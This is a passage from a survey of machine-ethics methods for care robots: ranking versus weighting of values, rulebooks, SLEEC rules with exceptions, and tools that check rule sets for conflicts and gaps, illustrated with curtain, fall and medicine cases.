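With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states and each proof took less than a minute. With three, Bremner and colleagues stopped the search after a week. The model allowed every combination of comparison results, including impossible cycles in which task A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No task is best in such a cycle, so the governor chooses nothing. They then assumed that the comparisons were consistent, which ruled out cycles and reduced the model to 1,708,076 states. Each proof took between 64 and 76 hours. Under the same assumption, they proved that the governor always chooses a task.

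Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks enough because the governor generates three. During a rescue, however, the robot compared five: those three and the two it started with. The properties probably still hold with five tasks, because the chosen task has to beat every other one, but the search did not cover that case.

In the physical tests, one Nao robot ran the governor and another played the person. They moved around a 3 by 2.5 metre arena containing a "dangerous" object and a safe one.

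| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Its own goal was the dangerous object. | It went to the safe object. |
| The "person" ordered it to the dangerous object. | It obeyed. |
| The "person" walked towards danger. | It intercepted them, although this brought it closer to danger. |
| The "person" walked towards danger after ordering the robot there too. | It intercepted them first and then obeyed. |
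| The "person" walked towards danger, and an extra rule favoured waiting longer at the meeting point. | It intercepted them closer to the danger, but directly in their path. |

Bremner and colleagues report one representative trial of each test, so the results show that the governor can work but not how often it fails. The rescues were also easier than they would be in a home. The "person" walked at half the robot's speed and always stopped when the robot came within half a metre, whereas a real person could walk round it.

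The ranking in Asimov's laws suits a care home poorly. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a home robot might check that a smoker knows the risks and then leave them to smoke. A robot that strictly followed the laws could not do this, because they rank preventing harm to a person above that person's wishes. It would also call for help whenever a fallen user might be hurt, even if the user objected. The laws do not mention privacy or dignity.

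### Ranking the five demands

A designer cannot fill this gap by ranking dignity, privacy, orders, legality and trustworthiness without ties, because each of the 120 possible rankings gives the wrong answer in one of two cases. If a user orders the robot to read her lodger's medical letters aloud, it should refuse, so privacy should outrank orders. If she orders it to let in a plumber, who will see the family photographs in the hall, it should obey, so orders should outrank privacy.

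Other pairs of demands cause the same trouble. In this table of invented cases, trustworthiness stands for the duty to admit mistakes.

| Demands | The first should prevail | The second should prevail |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity and orders | A user orders the robot to imitate his room-mate's stammer. | A user with weak hands orders the robot to cut up his steak in front of guests. |
| Legality and orders | A user orders the robot to take a neighbour's parcel. | A user orders the robot to put the rubbish out an hour earlier than a by-law allows. |
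| Legality and privacy | The law requires a fault log, which happens to show when the user gets up. | A regulation requires a photograph of every noon medicine round, and at noon the user is in the bath. |
| Dignity and privacy | A user cannot clean himself after an accident, so the robot tells a carer. | A chiropodist keeps using the wrong title, and sending her the user's file would correct it. |
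| Trustworthiness and privacy | The robot has given a double dose and must say so at once, although a neighbour is listening. | The robot was ten minutes late with a reminder and can admit it after the neighbour leaves. |

Some readers will reject individual verdicts. Wright, who puts legal duties before merely ethical ones, might have the robot leave the rubbish indoors. But anyone defending a total order would have to reject at least one verdict in every row, as well as one about the lodger or the plumber.

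The two cases in each row involve the same demands but differ in how much is at stake. If demands are ranked, the slightest violation of a higher demand counts as worse than the gravest violation of a lower one. ETHAN's procedure works this way, since it records whether a plan violates a principle but not how badly. This causes less trouble for ETHAN because its principles are specific, and a violation such as hitting a person is seldom minor.

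A designer could therefore rank grades of violation, such as slight, serious and grave. With three grades for each demand, there would be 15 items to rank. Stakeholders would have to compare at most 90 pairs of items from different demands, which they could do in a few meetings. The results would then depend heavily on the boundaries between grades. If exposure becomes grave after ten seconds, one more second can make it rank as worse than every serious breach of the law.

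### Leaving some priorities open

The stakeholders may not agree on all 90 comparisons. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method for self-driving cars that does not require them to. A rule in their system is a function that gives each possible outcome a number for how badly it violates the rule, with 0 for full compliance. A rule against hitting people, for example, can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision at least slows down. A "rulebook" is a finite set of such rules with priorities between some or all of them. It compares outcomes as follows:

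x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less than y does

This example uses two rules for the curtains and invented numbers. One rule measures how long people outside can see the user undressed, and the other measures how long she waits for her order to be carried out.

| Outcome | Exposure (seconds) | Waiting (minutes) |
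|---|---|---|
| Open the curtains at once | 60 | 0 |
| Keep them closed until she is dressed | 0 | 30 |
| Hand her a dressing gown, then open them | 0 | 2 |

Even if the rules are unranked, the dressing gown is better than keeping the curtains closed, because it involves less waiting and no more exposure. But unranked rules don't settle whether it is better than opening the curtains at once, which involves more exposure but less waiting. The dressing gown is better if the designers rank exposure higher, and the robot should open the curtains at once if they rank waiting higher.

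Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change never reverse an existing strict preference in the rulebook: adding a priority between two rules, adding a new rule below all the others, and combining rules of equal rank into one, for instance as a weighted sum. A country could therefore set the most important priorities, and manufacturers could add detail without overturning them. Inserting a new rule higher up may reverse existing preferences. If the rules form a single ranked list, the method becomes a strict ranking again, but it still measures degrees of violation.

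nuTonomy, the company behind the work, used about 15 rules in its cars. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, sorted into about a dozen ranked groups and including one against scaring farm animals.

In one experiment by Censi and colleagues, a single priority changes how a car crashes. Two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres in front of the car, which is travelling at 9.5 metres per second and cannot stop in time. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake before it hits something. If avoiding collisions that are its fault takes priority, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving on the wrong side, which avoids blame but makes the impact faster. A care company could protect itself in the same way by ranking the harms it is liable for above all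 others, and its robots might then call an ambulance after every stumble. Censi and colleagues argue that priorities concerning safety and liability should come from regulation after public debate, not from engineers.

They present incomparable outcomes as an advantage, since a specification can leave open details that nobody cares about. For a care robot, outcomes may be incomparable because people care a great deal about them and cannot agree. The robot still has to act, so its planner will choose one, perhaps by picking the shorter movement. A designer can at least make the robot ask the user when outcomes are incomparable and there is time.

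Gaps can also appear when situations overlap. Dennis and colleagues gave ETHAN a complete ranking for each phase of flight and assumed that an aircraft is in only one phase at a time. But a care robot may be in two situations at once, such as dressing a user while a visitor is in the room. If the ranking for one situation compares privacy with speed and the ranking for the other compares privacy with politeness, neither may settle a choice between speed and politeness. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) mentions a later "situation-aware" rulebook, and notes that designers must document a rulebook's hierarchy explicitly in advance.

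### Adding up violations

Weights fill every gap, because any two totals are comparable. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, combine them with temporal logic and probability. Their example is a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Always keep the rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
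| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

The robot's world is a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. When norms conflict, the robot has no chance of obeying all of them, so maximising that chance would rank every course of action equally. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the robot suspend a norm for one step at a time, with a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The robot tries to suspend the least important norms for the shortest time that lets it keep the others.

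The method also uses a discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the penalties for later steps, and its value can matter as much as the weights. With a factor of 0.99, the penalty for suspending the injury norm 1,000 steps from now is about 1.7, less than the penalty for leaving the floor dirty for the next two steps. With a factor of 0.99999, the penalty for future injuries stays high, but the penalty for leaving the floor dirty for ever is 100,000, more than for an immediate injury. A designer who wanted to avoid both results would have to change the weights or limit how long the cleaning norm counts.

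Weights deal with uncertainty better than a strict ranking does. Suppose a user stumbles, gets up and tells the robot not to call anyone. Give disobeying her a weight of 1 and leaving a serious injury untreated a weight of 40. The robot should call if

chance of serious injury × 40 > 1

which means a chance above 2.5 per cent. If avoiding injury strictly outranked obedience, even one chance in a million would justify the call, so in practice the robot would ignore every refusal. A designer could avoid this by treating very small risks as zero, but that requires a threshold, and someone has to choose it.

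The weakness of weights is that many small violations can add up to outweigh a serious one. For example, a care home resident has slipped in the shower. He is unhurt but naked, in full view of the corridor, and cannot get up. The robot can find the nearest carer quickly only by switching on the location badges of everyone in the building for a minute. Its designers have given the loss of privacy from each badge a weight of 1, and the indignity of leaving him there a weight of 100. If more than 100 people are wearing badges, a robot that minimises the total will leave him there.

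- With 80 people in the building, finding a carer costs 80, so the robot does it.
- With 120 people in the building, finding a carer costs 120, so the robot leaves him on the floor.

So whether he gets help depends on how many visitors came that afternoon. A higher score would only raise the number of people needed to outweigh him, as in Hooker and Kim's case of the jailed manager. Ranking dignity above privacy would protect him however many visitors there were, but it would also make the robot track 120 people to spare someone a stained shirt.

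Thresholds like those in Bremner and colleagues' governor would help here, because each brief use of a badge would count as harmless. But the robot could then look up the same person every minute of the day, and together the lookups would reveal her whole routine.

### Using several principles at once

HERA, the software library that also contains the "mere means" rule, lets a robot apply several principles to the same model of a situation. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel describe these principles in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, and two of them are directly relevant to ranking and weighing.

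The utilitarian principle adds up the values of an option's consequences and permits the option if no alternative has a higher total. The Pareto principle permits an option unless an alternative dominates it, meaning that the alternative keeps all the option's good consequences, brings no new bad ones, and improves on it in at least one respect. This requires classifying each consequence as good or bad, but not measuring how good or bad it is.

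| Choice | Utilitarian principle | Pareto principle |
|---|---|---|
| Divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five | Only diverting it is permitted. | Both options are permitted. |
| Throw the heaviest of four people off a sinking boat, when he would drown with the others anyway | Only throwing him off is permitted. | Only throwing him off is permitted. |
| Tell a user, falsely, that the robot will be scrapped unless he exercises | Only lying is permitted. | Both options are permitted. |

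In the case of the lie, the user's false belief has a value of −1, his good health +5 and his poor health −5. Lying scores 4, so the utilitarian principle requires it. Under the Pareto principle, neither option dominates, because lying gives him a false belief and honesty leaves him in poor health.

The Pareto principle can rule out pointless harm. If the only bad consequences are exposing the undressed user and overruling her, handing her a dressing gown and then opening the curtains dominates both simpler options. But the result depends on which consequences the designer lists. If the two-minute wait also counts as a bad consequence, opening the curtains at once is no longer dominated, and the principle permits it. With a long enough list, nearly every option is best in some respect, and the principle permits nearly everything.

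Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot could hesitate and ask a person when its principles disagree. They cite a psychological study in which the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagreed in exactly the cases that people found morally difficult. This would give a care robot a practical way to detect hard cases, if somebody is available to answer.

HERA can also represent uncertainty about the values themselves. In one absurd example, a robot does not know whether baking a cake is good or bad, or whether killing three people is. It first gives all four combinations a probability of 1/4, and then sees someone praise a cake. Its confidence that baking is permissible rises from 75 to 90 per cent under the Pareto principle, but stays at 50 per cent under the utilitarian principle because killing might still be better. The utilitarian figure rises to 80 per cent only when the robot sees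 someone condemn a death. A care robot could learn from complaints in the same way how much a user minds being seen, but it would have to make mistakes before it received any.

### Values without a common scale

Many people would object to this arithmetic. Setting one indignity equal to 100 disclosures assumes that dignity and privacy share a unit, and nobody can say what would make 100 better than 90. Dennis and Fisher also point out that the features existing systems score can vary widely. One robot's list included both "good" and readiness, which mostly meant its remaining charge.

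One reply is that weights may simply be settings that make the robot behave as people want, and need not measure anything. Dennis and colleagues note that suitable weights can reproduce a ranking, and that the original version of their consequence-engine robot used weights for this purpose. If a plan can have at most nine violations at each of three ranks, weights of 1, 10 and 100 always give the same answer as the ranking. Someone who chooses 100 for this reason need not believe that a top-rank violation is a hundred times as bad as a bottom-rank one. The reply works as long as the robot stays within the limits its designers had in mind. It fails in the care home because the designers never considered a building with 120 people in it.

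Replacing the weights with a ranking still requires comparing the values. Ranking dignity strictly above privacy implies that no loss of privacy, however large, could matter as much as one indignity, which is a stronger claim than any finite weight implies.

A more promising reply is that people can compare particular cases without a general rate of exchange. GenEth, which grew out of the Andersons' work, takes this approach. It compares two actions feature by feature and learns from ethicists' examples which combinations of differences favour which action. In Dennis and Fisher's illustration, it might prefer an action that is more than two points worse for privacy if the alternative is more than one point worse for patient safety. The trade-off can differ in other parts of the scale, so no single weight has to hold everywhere. GenEth still needs a scale for each feature, and its verdicts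 in unfamiliar cases depend on how well it generalises from those examples.

One can also accept the objection and leave the values unranked, as a rulebook can. This is the most honest way to record a disagreement, but doing nothing also has consequences, because the resident remains on the shower floor while the robot waits for an answer.

The objection therefore counts against treating weights as measurements, but designers still have to choose. Combining the methods gives better results than using any one of them alone. Dennis and colleagues did this in a simple form in 2015, when they ranked people above robots and added up the harms within each group. For the care home, designers could rank leaving someone naked in public as worse than brief location checks or stained shirts, and use weights to compare those two lesser harms. The robot would then find a carer for the man in the shower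 however many visitors there were, but would not track 120 people because of a stain.

This still leaves a long list of comparisons to make, and many depend on one or two facts, such as whether the user is highly distressed or whether a neighbour is in the room. A designer who knows which fact reverses a verdict can write it into the rule as an exception, without ranking or weighing anything else.

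## Settling conflicts with rules that have exceptions

A rule with exceptions states what the robot should normally do and lists the circumstances in which it should act differently. The designers settle each conflict when they write the exception, so the robot never has to weigh privacy against autonomy during operation. Much of the work on such rules for robots concerns SLEEC rules, which capture social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements.

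### The parts of a rule

Calinescu and colleagues write SLEEC rules in a small formal language designed for lawyers and ethicists as well as engineers. A rule has this form:

```
when trigger and guard
then response within deadline
unless condition then other response
```

The trigger is an event the robot detects, such as a request or a fall. The guard is an optional condition on "measures", which are facts the robot can look up at any time, such as whether the user is dressed. The "unless" clause is called a defeater. If its condition holds, the robot gives the response named in the clause instead, or the rule does not apply if the clause names none. A rule can have several defeaters.

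A response can also be a prohibition. "Not call within 4 minutes" forbids a call at every moment of the four minutes.

This is the full curtain rule from Townsend and colleagues, slightly reworded:

```
when the user tells the robot to open the curtains
then the robot opens the curtains
unless the user is undressed,
  then the robot does not open the curtains and explains why
unless the user is highly distressed,
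  then the robot opens the curtains
```

| User asks | Dressed | Highly distressed | What the robot ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Open the curtains |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Open the curtains |
| Yes | No | No | Not open them, and explain why |
| Yes | No | Yes | Open the curtains |
| No | Either | Either | Nothing, under this rule |

The last row means that the rule does not stop the robot from opening the curtains unasked while the user is undressed. The designers need another rule to prevent this.

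The language also has the word "otherwise", which introduces a fallback for a missed duty. For example, a robot might have to reach a nurse within ten minutes, otherwise call an ambulance. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines a version of the language in which only a duty to act can have such a fallback. A contrary-to-duty obligation that follows a broken prohibition therefore needs its own rule, triggered by the violation. The University of Toronto's *CSI Cobot (Confident Safety Integration for Collaborative Robots)* gives a plain-English example in which the robot must avoid bumping into people, but if it bumps into someone, it must ask whether they are all right.

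### What "unless" means

Troquard and colleagues argue that "A unless B" means that A holds if B is false, and leaves open whether A holds if B is true. They note that listeners often assume B rules out A. For example, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests that she will miss the meeting if she is in Rome, but a speaker can add, without contradiction, that she might join remotely. If "unless" meant "either A or B, but not both", then "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" would mean that the robot never opens them for an undressed user, which would contradict the exception for high distress.

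They adopt the logician W. V. O. Quine's definition, in which "A unless B" means "if not B, then A". This is equivalent to "A or B, or both", and it leaves open what happens when B is true. It also has the odd result that A and B can change places, so that "the user is undressed unless the robot opens the curtains" has the same meaning as the original. This does no harm in SLEEC rules, because they use a longer construction in which the order matters:

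A unless B, in which case C = (not B implies A) and (B implies C)

The curtain rule then becomes three lines of classical logic:

```
asked and dressed implies O(open curtains)
asked and undressed and not highly distressed
  implies O(not open curtains) and O(explain)
asked and undressed and highly distressed implies O(open curtains)
```

A rule with n defeaters produces n + 1 such lines. *SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) uses the same translation to load SLEEC rules into FRET, an existing tool for managing the requirements of safety-critical systems.

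Troquard and colleagues' translation avoids deontic explosion because it treats "ought to open" and "ought not to open" as two separate variables with no axioms connecting them. If two rules produce both obligations, nothing else follows from the conflict. However, a solver will not detect the conflict unless an engineer adds a line stating that the two obligations cannot both hold.

The three-line translation above also assumes a grouping of the exceptions in which distress matters only if the user is undressed. Calinescu and colleagues instead let the outermost defeater that holds decide, which in a simple list is the last one that holds. Both groupings give the same table for the curtains. But if the distress clause also required a call to a carer, a dressed, highly distressed user would get the call under Calinescu and colleagues' reading but not under the translation. Troquard and colleagues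 mention the alternative grouping in a footnote. A team would have to agree on one grouping before writing its rules.

In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose dropping "unless" because they consider it ambiguous. They write: if the user is dressed, open the curtains; else if the user is not highly distressed, do not open them; else open them. This gives the same results and is easier to program, but the designer has to restate the conditions rather than just replace "unless". A literal conversion would begin "if the user asks, open the curtains; else if the user is undressed...", so the robot would open the curtains at every request without checking the exceptions.

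If the robot cannot tell whether a calm user is dressed, classical logic gives it no obligation either way. Troquard and colleagues also run the rule in Prolog, a programming language that treats whatever it cannot establish as false. In Prolog, the user counts as undressed unless the robot can confirm otherwise, so the curtains stay closed. This default is cautious about dress but less so about distress, because a user whose distress the robot fails to detect counts as calm.

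### From a principle to a rule

Townsend and colleagues' 2022 method for writing these rules has five stages. Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists, engineers and other stakeholders first list the principles that matter in the setting. The paper starts from the philosopher W. D. Ross's seven duties, including keeping promises, avoiding harm and justice, and adds others such as autonomy and privacy. The stakeholders then choose proxies, match them to what the robot can detect or do, and write preliminary rules.

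| Principle | Proxy | Capability | Preliminary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The user's instructions | Voice recognition, curtain control | When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them. |
| Privacy | Nobody seeing the user undressed | Curtain control | When the robot dresses the user, it closes the curtains. |
| Avoiding harm | The user's psychological health | Distress detection, video calls | When the user is distressed and fully dressed, the robot calls support by video. |

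In the third stage, the stakeholders look for ways that following a preliminary rule could damage another principle. In the fourth, they decide which principle matters more in that situation and write a defeater. In the fifth, they record the gains and losses from the longer rule, then check it for new problems.

The curtain rule went through this loop twice. The original rule served the user's autonomy but threatened their privacy, so it gained an exception for undressed users. That exception improved privacy but took away some of the user's autonomy, and a user who felt overruled might become highly distressed. Townsend and colleagues rated this harm as severe and added a second exception for distress.

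Each pass can also add requirements for the robot. The exception for distress requires the robot to detect distress, and if it does so with emotion recognition, another of Townsend and colleagues' rules requires it to inform the user. The ALMI team had to add capabilities that the robot did not need for cooking or calling, such as checking whether the user is busy before announcing a meal. If the robot cannot acquire a capability that a rule requires, the stakeholders have to choose another proxy or give up the rule.

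### When stakeholders disagree

The stakeholders may not agree on which principle matters more. Townsend and colleagues accept that further discussion can sharpen a disagreement instead of resolving it. They argue that an inclusive process still gives the rules some legitimacy, and that people can use the points they agree on to state precisely what they dispute. They recommend identifying the cases that remain in dispute and adopting a policy for handling them, but they do not say what the policy should be.

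In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) discuss a conflict in which a user refuses medicine. Stakeholders such as doctors, carers and patients choose the outcome in advance and the robot carries it out, so the robot and the user do not settle the matter between them, despite what the title might suggest. The interaction with the user consists of the reminder, the refusal and any later attempts.

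The proposal organises the choice with a "decision ladder", a diagram from the psychology of work. On the way up, the robot responds to an alert, gathers information and diagnoses the situation. At the top, people predict the consequences of each option and compare them with the overall goals. On the way down, the robot turns the chosen goal into tasks and actions. Under the proposal, people choose as if they did not know their own place in society, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, so a nurse would consider that she might be the patient.

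The ladder leads to four outcomes:

| Refused medicine | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Critical and urgent, such as an asthma inhaler | Gives it and calls support immediately |
| Critical but less urgent, such as an antibiotic | Waits two hours, then gives it and calls support |
| Not critical, such as a vitamin | Does not give it, and counts the refusal |
| Not critical, tenth refusal in a row | Calls support and resets the count |

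The formal rules in the paper differ from these descriptions in three ways. "Waits two hours" became "within 2 hours", which allows the robot to give the antibiotic at once. The exception for less urgent medicine covers only low urgency, so refusing medicine of medium urgency triggers the immediate response. The rule for vitamins requires the robot to count the refusal but does not forbid giving the vitamin anyway. All three slips weaken the effect of the user's refusal, and stakeholders who approved only the English version would not have noticed them.

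The stakeholders' choice is also open to challenge. "Gives it" presumably means giving medicine to someone who has said no, and many legal systems allow a competent adult to refuse even life-saving treatment. Townsend and colleagues leave the consultation with stakeholders to future work, so the four outcomes illustrate a possible decision rather than what patients and carers would choose. The ladder would help stakeholders see where they disagreed, perhaps over whether an antibiotic is critical, but it contains no method for settling the disagreement.

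### Four faults in a set of rules

Rules that are sensible individually can fail when combined. Feng and colleagues define four faults that a set of rules can have, in terms of the runs it allows.

A conflict occurs when the robot cannot obey all the rules that apply. In the simplest kind, triggering a rule always leads to a violation. For example, one rule might require the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a dressed user's request while another forbids opening them within 40 minutes of any request. Other conflicts are situational and arise only after a particular sequence of events. Suppose the robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling support, perhaps so that helpers can see in. If the curtains are still closed ten minutes after the call, and the user then makes a request that triggers a 30-minute ban on opening them, the ban lasts until the deadline.

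Two of Townsend and colleagues' rules might produce a situational conflict. One is the curtain rule, and the other requires the robot to close the curtains when it dresses the user, unless the home is on the third floor or above. If the second rule means keeping them closed throughout dressing, and a highly distressed user on the first floor orders them opened halfway through, the robot is required both to open the curtains and to keep them closed.

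A rule is redundant if the other rules already guarantee it. Suppose the robot must signal as soon as a dressed user asks for the curtains to open, and must open them within 20 minutes of signalling. A third rule requiring it to open them within 30 minutes of the request is redundant. But if someone later changes the 20 minutes to 40, the third rule is no longer redundant, so deleting it could cause problems.

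A set of rules is insufficient if it allows behaviour that people want to prevent. The curtain rule alone is insufficient because it doesn't stop a robot from opening the curtains unasked while the user is undressed. A set is over-restrictive if it rules out something the robot is supposed to do. In Feng and colleagues' example, the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It therefore has to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, although people want it to stay for at least 30 minutes.

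Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, builds on the LEGOS method for checking legal requirements. It translates the rules into first-order logic and tests for each fault by searching for a run:

| Fault | The tool searches for a run that | The fault exists if |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in every situation | obeys all the rules and triggers this one | there is no such run |
| Redundancy | obeys all the other rules and breaks this one | there is no such run |
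| Insufficiency | obeys all the rules and contains the unwanted behaviour | there is such a run |
| Over-restrictiveness | obeys all the rules and contains the wanted behaviour | there is no such run |

To find a situational conflict, the tool searches for a history in which every rule has been followed so far, but every possible continuation breaks at least one.

Mirani and colleagues' tool addresses the same problem by checking whether any robot could satisfy the rules whatever its surroundings do. In their example, a nursing home requires that the robot never be obliged to open a window in freezing weather, while a SLEEC rule obliges it to open the window if a dressed user asks. The two are consistent because both can hold on a warm day. But the robot controls neither the weather nor the user, and if a dressed user asks on a freezing day, it cannot satisfy both. Mirani and colleagues repair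 the SLEEC rule by limiting it to requests made in warmer weather. The repaired rule doesn't require the robot to open the window or explain itself when someone asks on a freezing day, though a designer could add a duty to explain.

Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC in nine case studies, including care robots, factory robots and drones that detect tree disease. Eight stakeholders, some technical and some not, wrote the rules, and the teams that used the tool included engineers, ethicists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists. The tool helped them find 62 faults in 233 rules, though a single fault can involve several rules. This count does not include mistakes of judgement. Software can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone, but it can find the other two kinds of fault only if people have written down what they want to prevent or preserve.

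### Repairing the fall rule

The rules for the ALMI care robot contain both a conflict and an over-restriction. Two of them matter here:

```
Smoke rule: when the smoke alarm sounds
            then call emergency support within 2 minutes

Fall rule:  when a person is on the floor
            then call emergency support within 4 minutes
            unless the person does not assent,
              then do not call emergency support within 4 minutes
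```

Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and then the smoke alarm sounds. In this timeline, "call due" marks the period in which the robot must make its call.

| Minutes after the fall | 0–1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall rule | No call | No call | No call | No call | Call allowed |
| Smoke rule, alarm at minute 1 | | Call due | Call due | | |
| Smoke rule, alarm at minute 3 | | | | Call due | Call due |

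If the alarm sounds at minute 1, the ban covers the whole period in which the robot must call, so the robot has to set aside one of the rules. If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot can wait until the ban ends and still call in time. The rules therefore conflict when the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. Calinescu and colleagues give three minutes for both this interval and the ban in their text, but four minutes for the ban in their table of rules.

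The fall rule also bans calls for an unconscious user, who cannot assent. This makes it over-restrictive for the first four minutes. After that, the robot may call but does not have to, because the defeater has removed the duty to call. The rule is then insufficient, since a robot could obey it and never call.

The repaired rule shortens the ban and limits it to people who can respond:

```
when a person is on the floor
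then call emergency support within 4 minutes
unless the person does not assent and is responsive,
  then do not call emergency support within 1 minute
```

An unresponsive user no longer meets the defeater's condition, so the robot must call within four minutes. The robot needs a way to detect responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reaction. The repair also works when the alarm follows a refusal, because a one-minute ban always leaves part of the two minutes free.

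It can fail when the alarm comes first. Suppose the alarm sounds at noon, and the robot has not yet called when the user falls at 12:01:30 and refuses help. The smoke rule requires a call by 12:02, but the ban lasts until 12:02:30. This conflict can arise whenever the user falls between one and two minutes after the alarm. A robot that calls as soon as it hears the alarm avoids the conflict, but the smoke rule allows the robot to wait.

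Calinescu and colleagues mention that the robot's runtime controls give the smoke alarm priority, which would resolve this case, but the revised rules don't include that priority. They also briefly describe the controls as blocking a call unless the user assents, without mentioning whether the user is responsive. A programmer who followed that description literally would bring back the original fault.

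A better repair might be to separate the two kinds of call. The conflict arises only because the rules use one event, "call emergency support", for both falls and fires, although the user refused help only with a fall. With separate events, the designers could have resolved the conflict without shortening the ban. Instead, because of a change made for fires, a fallen user's refusal now prevents the robot from calling for only one minute instead of four. After that, the robot's other software decides whether to call.

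The repaired rule also has trouble with a user who refuses help and then loses consciousness. In Feng and colleagues' version of the language, the robot evaluates the conditions when the trigger occurs. The user was responsive at that moment, so no duty to call arises later unless the robot detects a new fall. A further rule could cover this:

```
when a person on the floor stops responding
then call emergency support within 1 minute
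```

Experts find such repairs difficult by hand. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, gave two small groups of specialists in law, ethics and psychology 25 minutes to repair sets of rules with four deliberate faults. Working from the checker's raw output, each group repaired two of the faults. With a language model that explained the output and suggested changes, both groups repaired all four, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in 25. Each group used the model first and then worked on a different robot's rules without it, so fatigue or the change of robot could account for some of the difference.

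The study measured whether the faults disappeared, but not whether the repaired rules were good. The model could suggest removing a rule, for example, and deleting the fall rule would end its conflict with the smoke rule.

### Conditions that hold by degrees

"Undressed" and "highly distressed" have no sharp boundaries. Assadi and Inverardi model both conditions of the curtain rule with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1.

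The user scores each kind of garment by how far it makes them feel dressed. In the example, a dress scores 1, nightwear or a robe 0.8, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a top 0.4, and socks or a hat 0.1. The user also sets a threshold, here 0.8. A robe alone reaches it, as do a top and trousers together, at 0.9. Extra pairs of socks add nothing. Users can therefore differ on whether a nightdress is enough, which would not be possible with a yes-or-no classifier trained on other people's clothes.

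The published procedure adds up only distinct scores. If a user scored tops and trousers at 0.5 each, it would count 0.5 only once and treat someone wearing both as undressed.

For distress, the robot uses age, heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature. It works out how well each reading fits labels such as "medium" and "high", and a table of rules assigns a level of distress to each combination of labels. Low distress counts as 0.2, medium as 0.5 and high as 0.8. The final score is a weighted average, in which each rule's weight is the degree to which its worst-fitting condition holds:

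distress = sum of (level × weight) / sum of weights

In Assadi and Inverardi's example, the distress score is 0.635. Weights of 0.55 for medium and 0.45 for high would give this result, since 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.635. The robot treats any score above 0.6 as high distress, so it opens the curtains. With those weights, however, "medium" describes the user better than "high". When only these two levels apply, the score exceeds 0.6 if "high" has more than a third of the total weight.

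The readings also may not be reliable signs of distress. A fever can raise all three when the person isn't upset about the curtains, and someone crying quietly may have a normal pulse. Assadi and Inverardi illustrate the method with an example but do not test it on users.

The paper presents the method as a way of balancing privacy against the user's autonomy and health. But the robot converts the scores for dress and distress back into yes or no, then applies the same table as before. A user who scores 0.79 for dress and 0.59 for distress gets closed curtains, just like one who is naked and completely calm. To balance the two values, the rule would have to require less distress to open the curtains when the user is wearing more, which would mean giving the values weights.

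### Whether the list of exceptions can ever be complete

Townsend and colleagues quote and agree with Alan Turing's 1950 claim that nobody can produce rules for what a person should do in every conceivable situation. They also cite Horty, who doubts that anyone could state a rule with all its exceptions built in, let alone learn it or reason with it. The curtain rule itself is unfinished, since they mention a possible exception for a dark room at night but leave it out of the final version.

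The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend the opposite view. As Townsend and colleagues describe it, a principle can refer to all its relevant exceptions without listing them. For example, a robot might be required to obey "unless some other consideration defeats the reason to obey". This principle may well be complete, but an engineer needs to know which particular considerations the robot should detect, so the exceptions still have to be listed.

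Townsend and colleagues therefore stop adding exceptions when another would not increase their confidence in the rule. This is practical, but a team can be confident only because nobody has thought of the missing case. Calinescu and colleagues list formal criteria for stopping among the open problems.

Once the designers have named the facts that matter, software can search combinations of those facts for cases the designers overlooked, in which the rules conflict or allow something unwanted. It cannot detect that a relevant fact was never named. If the designers named only requests, dress and distress, the software will never generate a case with a fire engine in the street.

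A missing exception can be dangerous because the robot applies the rule anyway. Suppose a calm, undressed user smells burning and orders the robot to open the curtains so that she can signal to a firefighter outside. The robot refuses and explains that she is undressed. A designer should probably add "unless someone's life is in danger", but no sensor detects danger to life in general. The robot would need a list of specific dangers, and that list would be incomplete too.

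## What can be proved about the robot and its rules

After a team settles the robot's rules, its engineers still have to show that the design follows them. Any mistakes in the model of the robot or in the rules carry over into the proof.

### Comparing a design with a rule

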